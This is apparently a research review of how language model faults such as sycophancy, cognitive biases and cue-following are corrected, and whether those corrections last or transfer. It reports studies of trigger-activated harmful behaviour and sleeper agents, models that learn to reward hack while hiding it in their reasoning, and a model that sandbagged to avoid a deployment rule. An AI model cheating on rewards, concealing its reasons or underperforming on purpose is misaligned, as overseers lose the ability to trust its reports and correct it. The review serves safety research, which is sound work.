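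Some remedies create a trigger by design. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour together with a prompt that asks for or excuses it. The model learns to connect the behaviour with that prompt and behaves better without it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts could also bring the behaviour back. They trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it, and some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

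Some changes to the training weakened triggers. In one inoculation prompting experiment, the original prompt led DeepSeek-V3.1 to give harmful answers 18.4% of the time. When the training examples included another model's reasoning, the rate was 3.1%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning helped explain why the bad answer was appropriate in that context, so the model drew fewer conclusions about how to behave elsewhere.

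### Training against the trigger itself

If the trigger is known, consistency training can teach a model to ignore it, like any other cue. Gautam and colleagues tried this on three models trained on harmful advice about extreme sports with an inoculation prompt. The models gave almost no harmful answers without the prompt, but gave them 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when it was included.

The researchers collected 200 responses from each model without the prompt, then used BCT to train that model to give the same responses when the prompt was present. This cut the rate of harmful answers with the prompt by 96% to 100%. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models on 200 ordinary instructions. This reduced the rate only partially, so extra training alone does not explain the full improvement from BCT.

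It also carried over to new wordings. For the extreme sports models, the rate was at most 3% on paraphrases of the prompt and on prompts that hinted at the same behaviour. For models trained on harmful medical or financial advice, it was at most 4% on every prompt tested except the most hostile, which openly told the model to be malicious.

This is near transfer, from one version of a trigger to others like it. It worked because the models already behaved well without the prompt, so BCT could train them to copy those good responses. The developer also has to know roughly what the trigger is, and Dubiński's team found that triggers can be hard to guess.

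"Near zero" is also imprecise, because the main test used eight questions with five answers each. A model could give no harmful answers in those 40 and still have a true rate of several percent. If a fault as rare as the 0.41% in GPT-4o remained, a test of this size would miss it about 85% of the time.

### Whether a correction survives later training

Developers often fine-tune a corrected model again to add a skill or adapt it for a customer. A direct test of whether the correction lasts would be to train a model against sycophancy, fine-tune it on an unrelated task such as translation, and measure sycophancy again. The experiments on model organisms offer only indirect evidence of whether corrections last.

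Emergent misalignment is the clearest warning that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can override much broader training. GPT-4o had been through extensive safety training, but after Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, it gave bad answers, mostly to questions unrelated to the code. However, insecure code is itself harmful, so this doesn't show that harmless fine-tuning would have the same effect.

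Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a fault that the data doesn't target. After Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 1,868 ordinary instructions, it agreed with users' stated opinions 94.6% of the time, up from 90.7%. On political questions, the rate rose from 76.0% to 87.4%. However, the model's score for resisting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions improved from 65% to 74%, partly because it gave a clear answer more often. Unrelated training can therefore make one form of sycophancy worse while another appears to improve, so a developer who repeated only one of these tests would be misled.

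A small result from the experiment on inoculation prompts is more reassuring. The copies given extra training on 200 ordinary instructions still behaved well without the prompt, although many developers would use far more examples.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour tied to a trigger, in which the behaviour persisted through several kinds of later safety training. A correction may not last as well. The trigger never appeared in most of the later training, so little of that training counteracted the fault. Later training may counteract a correction much more often, for instance if a customer's examples reward the model for agreeing with users.

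### How far artificial faults resemble natural ones

An implanted fault may be easier to remove or detect than one that developed over the course of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal states of 33 model organisms with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even when the models were processing unrelated text. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking had internal changes associated with cooking. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

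These traces seem to come from training on many examples with the same theme. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed them, but in some cases it also made the intended behaviour harder to instil. A remedy that works on a model organism may be acting on such a trace, which a natural fault might not have.

Model organisms can also lose abilities unrelated to the fault. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two models that showed an implanted behaviour equally often, 71% of the time. One held a normal conversation, while the other repeated itself. The researchers also retrained 80 model organisms by teaching them to prefer one response over another, rather than to imitate examples. The retrained models kept more of their conversational ability and wrote more natural reasoning. The training method also affected how well one tool for reading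 a model's internal states could uncover the implanted behaviour. The study did not test remedies such as BCT, but it shows that two models with the same measured fault can give different results.

The sycophantic models in Africa and Mani's experiment are a fairly extreme case. They learned sycophancy from about 20 arithmetic problems, which the smaller models saw ten times each. An ordinary chatbot learns to please users from far more varied examples, and it can usually still answer a plain question. Africa and Mani leave open whether their models are good substitutes for naturally sycophantic ones. Their results give a strong reason to test for sycophancy after consistency training, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much it will change in a deployed chatbot.

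## Whether different inconsistencies share a cause

If several inconsistencies share a cause, removing that cause should reduce them all, but most of the evidence on causes is indirect. Psychologists have tested whether people prone to one bias are also prone to others, and language model researchers have studied when inconsistencies appear during training and what happens inside a model when it makes an error.

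### Correlations between biases in people

If biases share a cause that is stronger in some people than in others, people who show one bias should tend to show others, so people who are easily anchored, for example, should also tend to fall for sunk costs. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 undergraduates on seven biases: anchoring, overconfidence, base rate neglect, sunk costs, hindsight bias, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). The correlations between the biases were below 0.20.

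Poor measurement can also produce low correlations. Psychologists describe the quality of a test by its reliability, which is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a test that measures people without error. Unreliable tests shrink the correlation between two traits:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Teovanović and colleagues used several questions for each bias, and the resulting tests had reliabilities above 0.70 for every bias except hindsight bias. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.20 between them implies a true correlation of about 0.29. The two biases would then share about 8% of their variance, so most of what makes a person prone to one would be unrelated to the other.

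Intelligence explained little of the variation either. The biases correlated below 0.25 with tests of reasoning, tests of acquired knowledge and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. The researchers also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain the correlations. They found two factors but doubted that these were robust, and concluded that a single factor of rationality is implausible. Teovanović (2016), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, adds that this is unsurprising, because biases depend on the situation as well as the person, and different biases arise in different situations.

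Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies with 58,808 participants. They note that some research supports a common competence behind several biases, while studies with more varied tasks support several factors. Unreliable measurement probably explains part of the disagreement. Of 78 studies that used several questions per task, only 14 reported how reliable their scores were. Published reliabilities ranged from 0.17 to 0.85 for framing and from 0.03 to 0.76 for sunk costs. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.30, their scores would correlate at only 0.30 even if the biases they measured had exactly the same cause.

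The factors found also depend on the choice of questions. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, different versions of the same bias tasks produced very different factors. Ceschi et al. (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, suggest that published one- and two-factor solutions are based more on theory than on evidence, because the studies behind them included few bias tasks.

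Even with perfect measurements, correlations between biases would not reveal a cause that affects everyone equally, because they depend on differences between people. If nobody in a group knew that small samples are unreliable, this could lead all of them into several errors without making the errors correlate, and one lesson might then correct them all. The low correlations are good evidence against a strong general trait of rationality, but smaller groups of biases may still come from not knowing the same principle. The statistical biases that improved in Aczel and colleagues' training may be one such group.

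### Cognitive biases and pretraining

Researchers can look for causes more directly by varying how a language model is trained. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Instruction tuning follows, and many developers then add preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pretraining and fine-tuning affect 32 cognitive biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds to measure chance variation. Each bias score compares the model's average answer with and without a trigger. In an anchoring test, for example, the model chose how much of a budget to allocate,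 and the trigger was a question about whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

Each model's 32 scores form a profile. Models with the same pretraining had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data. The researchers found further support for this pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two common datasets.

Fine-tuning still had large effects on individual biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, one measure of belief bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 after its original instruction tuning, and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. Itzhak and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out or modifies, but they did not examine the models' internal workings.

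The result also provides little evidence about whether the 32 biases share a cause. Each bias could come from a different pattern in the pretraining text, and models with the same pretraining would still have similar bias profiles. Fine-tuning can also reduce a bias that originates in pretraining, since BCT greatly reduced several of GPT-3.5's biases without repeating its pretraining.

### Sycophancy through the stages of training

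Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, reasoning that people often prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing three open models after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer after a rebuttal, and another measured how often it sided with a user's stated opinion. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings or accepting their assumptions when they ask for advice. The table gives the scores in percent.

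| Test and model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
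| Social: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every comparison, the instruction-tuned model already scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training.

Scores on the three tests also moved in different directions. Between pretraining and the final model, all three models became less likely to give in to rebuttals but more likely to agree with opinions and to be socially sycophantic. If a single tendency to please users caused all three behaviors, the scores should have moved the same way. The comparison with the pretrained models is rough, because those models often write incoherent answers that the researchers had to exclude. But Tülu 3's scores also diverged after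 instruction tuning, falling by 5.2 points on rebuttals and rising by 8.7 on opinions.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two behaviours that look even more alike have different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five families. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question. In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

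Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often than the pretrained model it came from.

Yao and colleagues also separated how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured firmness as the log of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is how much this falls when the claim appears:

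$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{suggested})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{own} \mid \text{claim})}{p(\text{suggested} \mid \text{claim})}$$

Suppose a model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested answer 10%, and a user's claim changes these to 30% and 40%. The ratio falls from 6 to 0.75, a push of ln 8, or about 2.1, and the model switches. A firmer model that started at 90% and 1% would keep its answer after the same push, because its ratio would fall only from 90 to about 11. Further training made models firmer, so a model can switch less often while giving users' claims just as much weight. The same could be true of a model trained against sycophancy, and one could not tell from the biased reasoning rate alone.

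Differences in the objections might explain why the two studies seem to conflict about pretrained models. In Yang and colleagues' test, pretrained models gave in 59% to 78% of the time to rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. The objection in the other study contained no evidence. A pretrained model that defers to claims in its prompt might well defer to a claim in a rebuttal.

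Fixing one inconsistency may reduce another even if the two have different origins. The two behaviours may have arisen at different stages, but Chua and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced both in GPT-3.5. However, some of the training examples involved users who rejected an answer.

### Directions and steering

Researchers can also look for causes in a model's internal states. They collect states from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

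$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The result, *w*, is called a linear direction. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If the states averaged (3, 1) in flattering responses and (1, 1) in plain ones, the direction for flattery would be (2, 0), which means that the first number is higher on average in flattering responses.

Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model does. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its states:

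$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

If the direction affects flattery, a positive α should make the model flatter people more and a negative α should make it flatter them less. Researchers compare two directions by calculating their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The directions (2, 0) and (0, 3) have a similarity of 0, so moving a state along one does not move it along the other.

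### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method to separate sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Agreement is sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine when the user's claim is correct. Praise includes telling the user that they are brilliant. The main experiments used only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a wrong claim.

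In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every layer.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered each behaviour separately. The table shows the change in the steered behaviour in percentage points, averaged over layers. The figure in brackets is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

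| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation roughly half the time on harder questions about common misconceptions. Steering was less selective on these questions, but it still affected sycophantic agreement at least 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours.

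These results are good evidence that a model can agree with wrong claims more often without also praising users more. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a behaviour is corrected. In the main experiment, the models almost never agreed with wrong claims before steering, so the researchers had to increase that behaviour and could not test the effect of reducing it. Steering also changes only the chosen direction, whereas fine-tuning can change anything in the model that helps it match the training examples. The direction for praise may also partly represent the fact that a compliment has just appeared, because the researchers inserted the praise into the example responses.

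The early layers may help explain why training against sycophancy can make a model agree less with everyone, including users who are right. In those layers, the models distinguished agreement from disagreement but not right claims from wrong ones, so a correction that weakened this signal would reduce agreement with both. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern after BCT, and Ma's team often found that models trained to resist pressure also became worse at accepting good evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so the connection is only a possibility.

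Yang and colleagues used questions about users' opinions to extract a sycophancy direction from each of three models, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from instruction tuning, which also supplied much more text than preference training. But if praise and agreement with factual errors have directions of their own, these scores may not show where those behaviours came from.

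### One instruction and many biases

If many biases came from carelessness, telling a model to be careful should reduce most of them. Huang and colleagues, whose steering experiment covered four families of bias, also tested this on 30 biases of judgement. They told GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate every option fairly. The score is how often a model gave the same answer with a bias trigger as without one, averaged over the three models. The table shows three of the five largest gains and three of the five largest losses.

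| Bias | Change in points | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overestimating one's influence on events) | +7.7 | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| In-group bias (favouring one's own group) | +7.0 | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing effect | +6.6 | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting (treating equal sums of money differently) | −16.6 | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling winning investments but keeping losing ones) | −19.6 | 82.4% | 62.8% |
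| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | −21.0 | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The losses are more convincing than the gains. With about 100 questions per bias and three models, a 7.7-point change is only a little over twice its standard error, and chance could easily produce one change that large among 30 biases. A 21.0-point drop is more than five times its standard error.

The drop is harder to interpret because the untriggered question apparently did not include the instruction. If the instruction changed how a model answers questions about money in general, its answers to the triggered and untriggered questions would match less often even if the trigger had no more influence than before. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with sound rules of thumb for financial decisions. Either way, the same instruction raised some scores and lowered others, which is hard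 to explain if a general lack of care causes all 30 biases.

The same study shows that a direction can easily appear to represent a bias when it represents something simpler. Huang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to tell biased prompts from unbiased ones. The first probes classified more than 99% of prompts correctly, even at the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text. The researchers realised that only the unbiased prompts contained a debiasing instruction, so the probes could succeed by detecting it.

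They then added advice about the same rule of thumb to both sets of prompts, with one version recommending it and the other warning against it. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, but they may only have detected which advice the model had received. The steering experiment gives this doubt some support, because its directions came from these prompts and reduced bias hardly more than random directions did.

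### What different remedies change

Gautam and colleagues compared four methods of training Gemma 3 4B to resist suggested answers: BCT, ACT, MLPCT and attention consistency training (AttCT). AttCT matches the model's attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. For each method, the researchers measured the direction in which training had shifted the model's internal states, on average, over 300 questions.

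ACT, MLPCT and AttCT train different internal quantities, but they shifted the model's states in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79 in the middle layers. BCT's shift was nearly at right angles to theirs in those layers and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper ones. A copy fine-tuned on ordinary instructions did not share the common direction, so fine-tuning in general does not explain it. Training with two of ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, either mixed together or one after the other, generally did no better than the stronger one alone, which is also what one would expect if they make much the same change.

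Gautam and colleagues describe the three methods as acting through a single pathway. In one test, they added each method's shift to the original model and then cancelled its effect at a later layer. This removed almost all of the shift's influence on the answers for all four methods, including BCT. But that result was nearly guaranteed, because an early layer can affect the answer only through the states it passes to later layers.

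In a second, more informative test, the researchers copied the state at layer 26 from the ACT model into the original model, using questions on which the original had followed a wrong suggestion and the trained models had not. The original model then answered correctly 78% of the time, while copying states from early layers had little effect. But a state at layer 26 may already contain much of the answer, so although the test shows that the corrected answer is available there, it doesn't show where the fault begins.

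BCT may differ from the other three methods, which resemble one another, simply because it did not work on this model. On general-knowledge questions, the biased reasoning rate was 52.0% before training and 52.4% after BCT, while the other methods reduced it to between 0.1% and 3.9%. Repeating the analysis on Qwen3-4B, where BCT nearly halved the rate on held-out questions, would better show whether BCT corrects the fault in a different way.

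### From pathways to causes

Separate directions can have a common cause earlier in the model. The two kinds of agreement have nearly the same direction in the early layers but almost unrelated directions at layer 25. The common cause may also lie in the model's training. If raters reward both praise and agreement, preference training could produce a separate mechanism for each. Steering one would then leave the other unchanged, but retraining with better ratings might weaken both.

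A shared pathway does not establish a shared cause either. Gautam and colleagues compared several remedies for one fault, so their results cannot show whether two faults have the same origin. Even if remedies for different faults changed the same states, the faults could have begun separately. Any two influences on an answer must meet before the model produces it, so a remedy for one that acts after they meet can suppress both without removing a common cause.

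Predicting transfer depends mainly on knowing what a particular correction changes. Gautam and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 3 27B against different faults, and these copies offer a way to study this. The copy trained against jailbreaks also showed much less frustration when users rejected its answers. Researchers could copy the internal changes from that training into the original model, a few layers at a time, and measure both faults. If the same changes reduced both, the correction would be acting on something the faults share, whereas if each fault responded to different changes, the training would have made two separate repairs.

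Testing for a common cause in training would require changing the training. Yang and colleagues recommend selecting data more carefully at every stage, but they did not train new models to test this. One could remove the most sycophantic examples from the instruction data, retrain the model and repeat all three of their tests. A control model would be trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. If all three scores fell further than in the control, the removed examples would be a shared cause of the three behaviours, even if the behaviours had separate directions inside the model.

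## Training models to report their reasoning honestly

Most of the corrections described so far change a model's answers. Developers can also train a model to say what produced its answers without trying to change them, and improving one of these behaviors may not improve the other. Suppose a model follows a user's wrong hint on 20 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in only two of its explanations for those answers. After training to ignore hints, it follows them on 10 questions and mentions the hint in one explanation. It makes half as many mistakes, but its explanations still omit the hint in 90% of the cases where the hint changes its answer.

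Someone who reads the model's reasoning to catch such cases will miss

$$\text{undetected influence} = \text{influence rate} \times (1 - \text{admission rate})$$

In the example, this rate falls from 18% to 9%. Training the model to admit the hint's influence in 11 of the original 20 cases would also lower it to 9%, but would not prevent any mistakes.

Pres and colleagues expect the two kinds of training to help each other, because a well-behaved model is easier to explain and a model that can explain itself is easier to control. Most of the results from the experiments with cues are evidence against this.

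Reasoning models, which developers train largely by rewarding correct answers, seem more open about their reasoning than ordinary models. Young cites an earlier comparison that found this for three reasoning models, although it tested only sycophancy hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, and found that reasoning models were more faithful, though not entirely.

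Rewarding a model for its answers can also teach it to cheat without saying so. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues sometimes rewarded models for wrong answers and included cues in the prompt that showed which wrong answers would be rewarded. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the models learned to exploit the cues but rarely mentioned them.

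### Which correction survives a reward for cheating

Turpin's team asked whether a model could learn to admit this kind of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of the cues from Chua and colleagues' experiment, the squares and the post hoc cue. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, builds its main examples in three steps:

1. Find a question on which the cue changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't admit it.
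2. Take the reasoning that the model wrote without the cue, and have Claude 4 Sonnet edit it so that it reaches the cued answer and gives the cue as the reason.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the edited reasoning when it sees the cue.

One question concerned a state that refused to buy from companies doing business with Cuba. The model originally chose C. In the edited reasoning, the stated reason for choosing B was that an earlier response pointed to it. When a cue had not changed the answer, the training example contained ordinary reasoning with no admission of the cue's influence.

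The researchers trained a second copy with BCT on the same two cues and left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning. In 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward only for giving that answer. The other questions had no cue, and the model earned a reward for the right answer.

This stage used seven cues, including a claim that a Stanford professor favours an answer and Python code that showed which answer it would accept. Five of the seven were new to the prepared copies, and the table gives the results for those five.

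| Preparation | Admits influence, before RL | Undetected influence, before RL | Admits influence, after RL | Undetected influence, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| BCT | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Admission training | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

BCT had cut the influence of the five cues from 10% to 2.5%, but this reduction disappeared after reinforcement learning (RL), when all three copies followed cues more than 99% of the time. Admission training did not prevent the cheating either, but it made almost all of it visible.

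The test was much harder on BCT than on admission training. It rewarded the models for following cues, which BCT had taught them not to do, and ignored what they wrote about the cues. Turpin and colleagues expected this and give it as the reason for their approach. Their result shows that a correction can disappear when later training rewards the fault, which is a harsher test than fine-tuning on an unrelated task. It doesn't show that admissions are more durable in general, because the reward didn't discourage them. Penalising suspicious-looking reasoning can remove the signs of a fault without correcting it.

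In another run, the researchers kept three of the five new cues out of reinforcement learning. All three copies still learned to follow those cues about 70% of the time, so the cheating had transferred to them. The copy with admission training admitted the influence in 74% of those cases. Its rate of undetected influence was 15%, compared with 63% for the unprepared copy and 66% for the one trained with BCT.

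### Admitting too much

Admissions are of little use if the model also reports being influenced by cues that had no effect. Before reinforcement learning, the copy with admission training correctly made no admission in 97% of the cases where a new cue had not changed its answer.

Turpin and colleagues averaged the admission rate with the share of uninfluenced answers for which the model correctly didn't blame the cue. A model that admits influence every time scores 50%. The copy's score started at 68%, peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning and then fell to 57%. If it was admitting 94% of real influences by then, it must have blamed the cue in about 80% of the cases where the cue had changed nothing. Few such cases remained because the model now followed nearly every cue, so admitting influence every time would have been accurate in almost every case. The experiment therefore can't show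 how much of the 94% was honest reporting rather than habit.

The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, the model often named both the cued answer and the answer it would otherwise have given. Afterwards, it usually admitted only that it had noticed a hint. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes similar vagueness in models without admission training. When models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned the hack in their reasoning, they generally did so in passing.

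Admission training cost little accuracy. On questions without cues, the model's score fell from 73% to 70%, about as much as with BCT.

### Consistency without silence

BCT made the model less honest about the influence that remained. After reinforcement learning, the model never admitted the influence of three of the new cues. This is a problem for monitoring because even one admission can alert a developer to look for other cases.

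Imran and colleagues saw a similar drop in how often Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned cues, which they attribute to BCT's cue-free targets. Copies fine-tuned without cues mentioned them about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

This rate can fall even when a model is just as honest as before. Imran and colleagues counted mentions only when a model's answer switched to the cued option, and on a very hard test some of those switches happen by chance. Suppose that cues cause 15 switches and chance causes five, and the model mentions the cue in nine of the 15. Its rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If training reduces the switches caused by cues to five, the model mentions the cue in three of them, and chance still causes five, the rate falls to 3 out of 10, or 30%. In both cases, the model mentions the cue in 60% of the switches that cues caused.

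The cues' weaker influence can't explain most of the drop in mentions after BCT. In Llama, rate matching reduced the influence of held-out cues as much as BCT did, yet the model mentioned them about as often as before. In GPT-OSS-20B, BCT didn't reduce the average influence of held-out cues, but the model still mentioned them less.

Rate matching, which bases its reward only on how often the cued answer appears, made GPT-OSS-20B mention the held-out cues more often on average but the trained cue significantly less often. Imran and colleagues warn that mentions can drop when nearly every response that mentions a cue also follows it, because the reward then can't discourage following the cue without also discouraging mentioning it. They suggest adding a separate reward for mentioning cues but did not test this.

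Their count of mentions is also generous because it includes any text that would make no sense without the cue. A monitor who didn't know which cue to look for would probably notice fewer of these mentions.

### How far admissions spread

Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the cues they held out were fairly similar to the ones they trained on. Hase and Potts (2026) ran a wider test in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, training models on six cues and testing them on six others.

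Their method judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do in a different situation. The model answers a question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning given with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, and training favours the rewritten version. The model must therefore report when a cue changed its answer and must not attribute its answer to a cue that had no effect.

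In one example, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving. She asked whether this was a big deal and said she thought it wasn't. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her before and after training. Before training, it noted her opinion but argued that the offence was minor. After training, it called the act inconsiderate and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

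Hase and Potts combine admissions and false admissions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{admission rate} \times (1 - \text{false admission rate})}$$

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's rate of detected admissions that a cue had influenced its answer from 12% to 87%. The trained model wrongly blamed a cue in fewer than 3% of other cases. Together, these rates give a score of about 92%, on a measure that gives zero to a model that always blames the cue.

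Much of the gain carried over to cues that were absent from training. On general-knowledge questions with the six held-out cues, the score rose from 35% to 70% for the largest Qwen3 model tested and from 35% to 61% for the smallest. Training on general-knowledge questions also improved GPT-OSS-20B's score by 28 to 47 points on three datasets covering other subjects, including one of medical questions. Telling a model about the test and asking for faithful reasoning helped too, but much less than training did.

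Training on rewritten explanations seems to improve transfer. GPT-OSS-120B scored 81% on the held-out cues after this training, compared with about 67% after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward.

The training barely helped with cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues that favour an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts describe this as a failure to generalise and suspect that the negation in the dissuading cues is the difficulty. But their account of the experiment suggests that they trained on these cues as well, in which case the method barely worked even on a fault it targeted.

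Hase and Potts also trained separate models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's predictions improved by only about two points, and in some datasets this was because the answers had become more predictable, not because the explanations had become more useful. They saw no transfer between this training and the training on cues, so learning to admit that a remark in the prompt was persuasive evidently doesn't teach a model to give better reasons in general.

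The training may also change how the model reaches its answer. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, so it may agree with the user partly because it has just written that it will. The explanation would then be accurate only because of that change. It would still be useful to a monitor, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model has learned to observe its own reasoning.

### Confessions after the answer

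OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers as usual and then, on request, writes a separate report, which can't influence the answer because it comes afterward. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. Admissions never lower the reward for the answer, so a model can be rewarded for breaking an instruction and again for admitting it.

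The method depends on honesty being the easier way to earn that second reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating earns the reward more often, so the model learns to cheat. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that cheated can show how it did so, and if the judge accepts this more than half the time, an honest confession earns the second reward more often than a false one.

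OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their actual length, and the judge became less accurate as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures. As in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the model kept admitting the fault while the reward encouraged it. The researchers did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so part of the improvement in confessions may have had another cause.

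The test datasets covered hacking, hallucination and scheming, among other behaviours, and were held out from training. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. The total includes responses with nothing to confess, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. These behaviours are also hard to call held-out faults, because the model was trained to report on every instruction, whatever its subject.

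Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say plainly that it had failed and less likely to say it was unsure. OpenAI's researchers had found no deliberate omissions before training either, so the model may have become more thorough without becoming more honest.

On a test of sandbagging, in which models underperform on purpose, the model appeared to admit to it less often after training. Most of the failures were borderline. In these, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which is the part that matters most for honest reasoning. It was trying to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

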